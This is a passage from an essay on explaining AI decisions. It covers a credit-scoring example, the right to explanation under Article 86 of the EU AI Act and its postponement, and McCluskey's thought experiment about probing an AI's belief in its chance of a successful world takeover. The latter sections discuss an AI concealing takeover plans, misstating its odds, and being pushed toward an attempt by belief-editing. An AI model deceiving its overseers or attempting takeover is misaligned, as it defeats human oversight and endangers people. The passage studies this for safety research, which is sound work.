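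This is close to McCluskey's standard for a good explanation, although the court suggested it without requiring it in every case. The case is also technically easy because the data included details such as date of birth and address. The firm can change an address in its records and rerun the assessment without finding out what the system believes. If a network had guessed the customer's income from her address, changing the address would show that the address mattered, but not that the guess was wrong.

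Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems significantly affect them. They can obtain a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This account doesn't have to show how the answer would change if one feature were different.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems under product safety rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* locates the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter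 IX, so the delay doesn't seem to apply to it directly. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. A company could argue that the right doesn't cover any system until December 2027.

### "Do you plan to take over the world?"

McCluskey's harder example is an AI's answer to this question. He suggests that the answer could depend on whether the AI expects to succeed, whether someone recently asked it to try, or whether its understanding of morality forbids it. The answer could also always be "no", because admitting to such a plan would be unwise.

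Neither alternative to finding the belief helps much here. McCluskey expects small changes to the question to explain little, since the answer probably depends on something else. A bottleneck that made the AI state its chance of success first would be little better, because an AI willing to hide a plan might also misstate its chances.

GPT-4 was less useful here than it had been for the oak. It suggested features such as the AI's programming and its lack of ambition, which McCluskey thought were unrealistic to alter in an experiment. He had hoped GPT-4 would suggest the AI's belief about its own chance of success. Researchers could change that belief inside the AI and see whether its answer about its plans changed. He was nervous about prompting GPT-4 towards this idea, in case that taught it how to deceive people.

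To find a belief about height, a researcher can measure 2,000 plants, but nobody has a list of attempted takeovers with known results. She could train a probe on chances that people can check, such as how often the AI wins from a given chess position, and then apply it to taking over the world. That would be very far from the probe's training data, and Barenholtz's probes did worse than guessing the average on a continent left out of theirs. She could also check that the readings are coherent, since the chance of taking over the whole world can't exceed the chance of taking over any one country in it. But the AI was trained on a great deal of writing about what people think of AI takeovers, and a probe that picked up those opinions instead of the AI's own belief could pass the same check.

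Changing the belief is also dangerous. McCluskey points out that raising an AI's estimate of its chances might lead it to try. He would rather this happened while its creators were testing it than unexpectedly, but he considers that "hardly as safe an approach as we'd ideally want". Lowering the estimate would be safer, but it would not explain why an AI already answers "no", just as making the oak shorter would not explain why the model called it a bush.

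The AI might also keep answering "no" when asked whether it plans a takeover, even after a researcher raised its estimate of the chance of success from 1% to 90%. It might consider a takeover wrong whatever the odds, or it might deny having such plans whatever it intends. To find out which, she would have to give it the higher estimate and watch what it does, which is the experiment most likely to go wrong.
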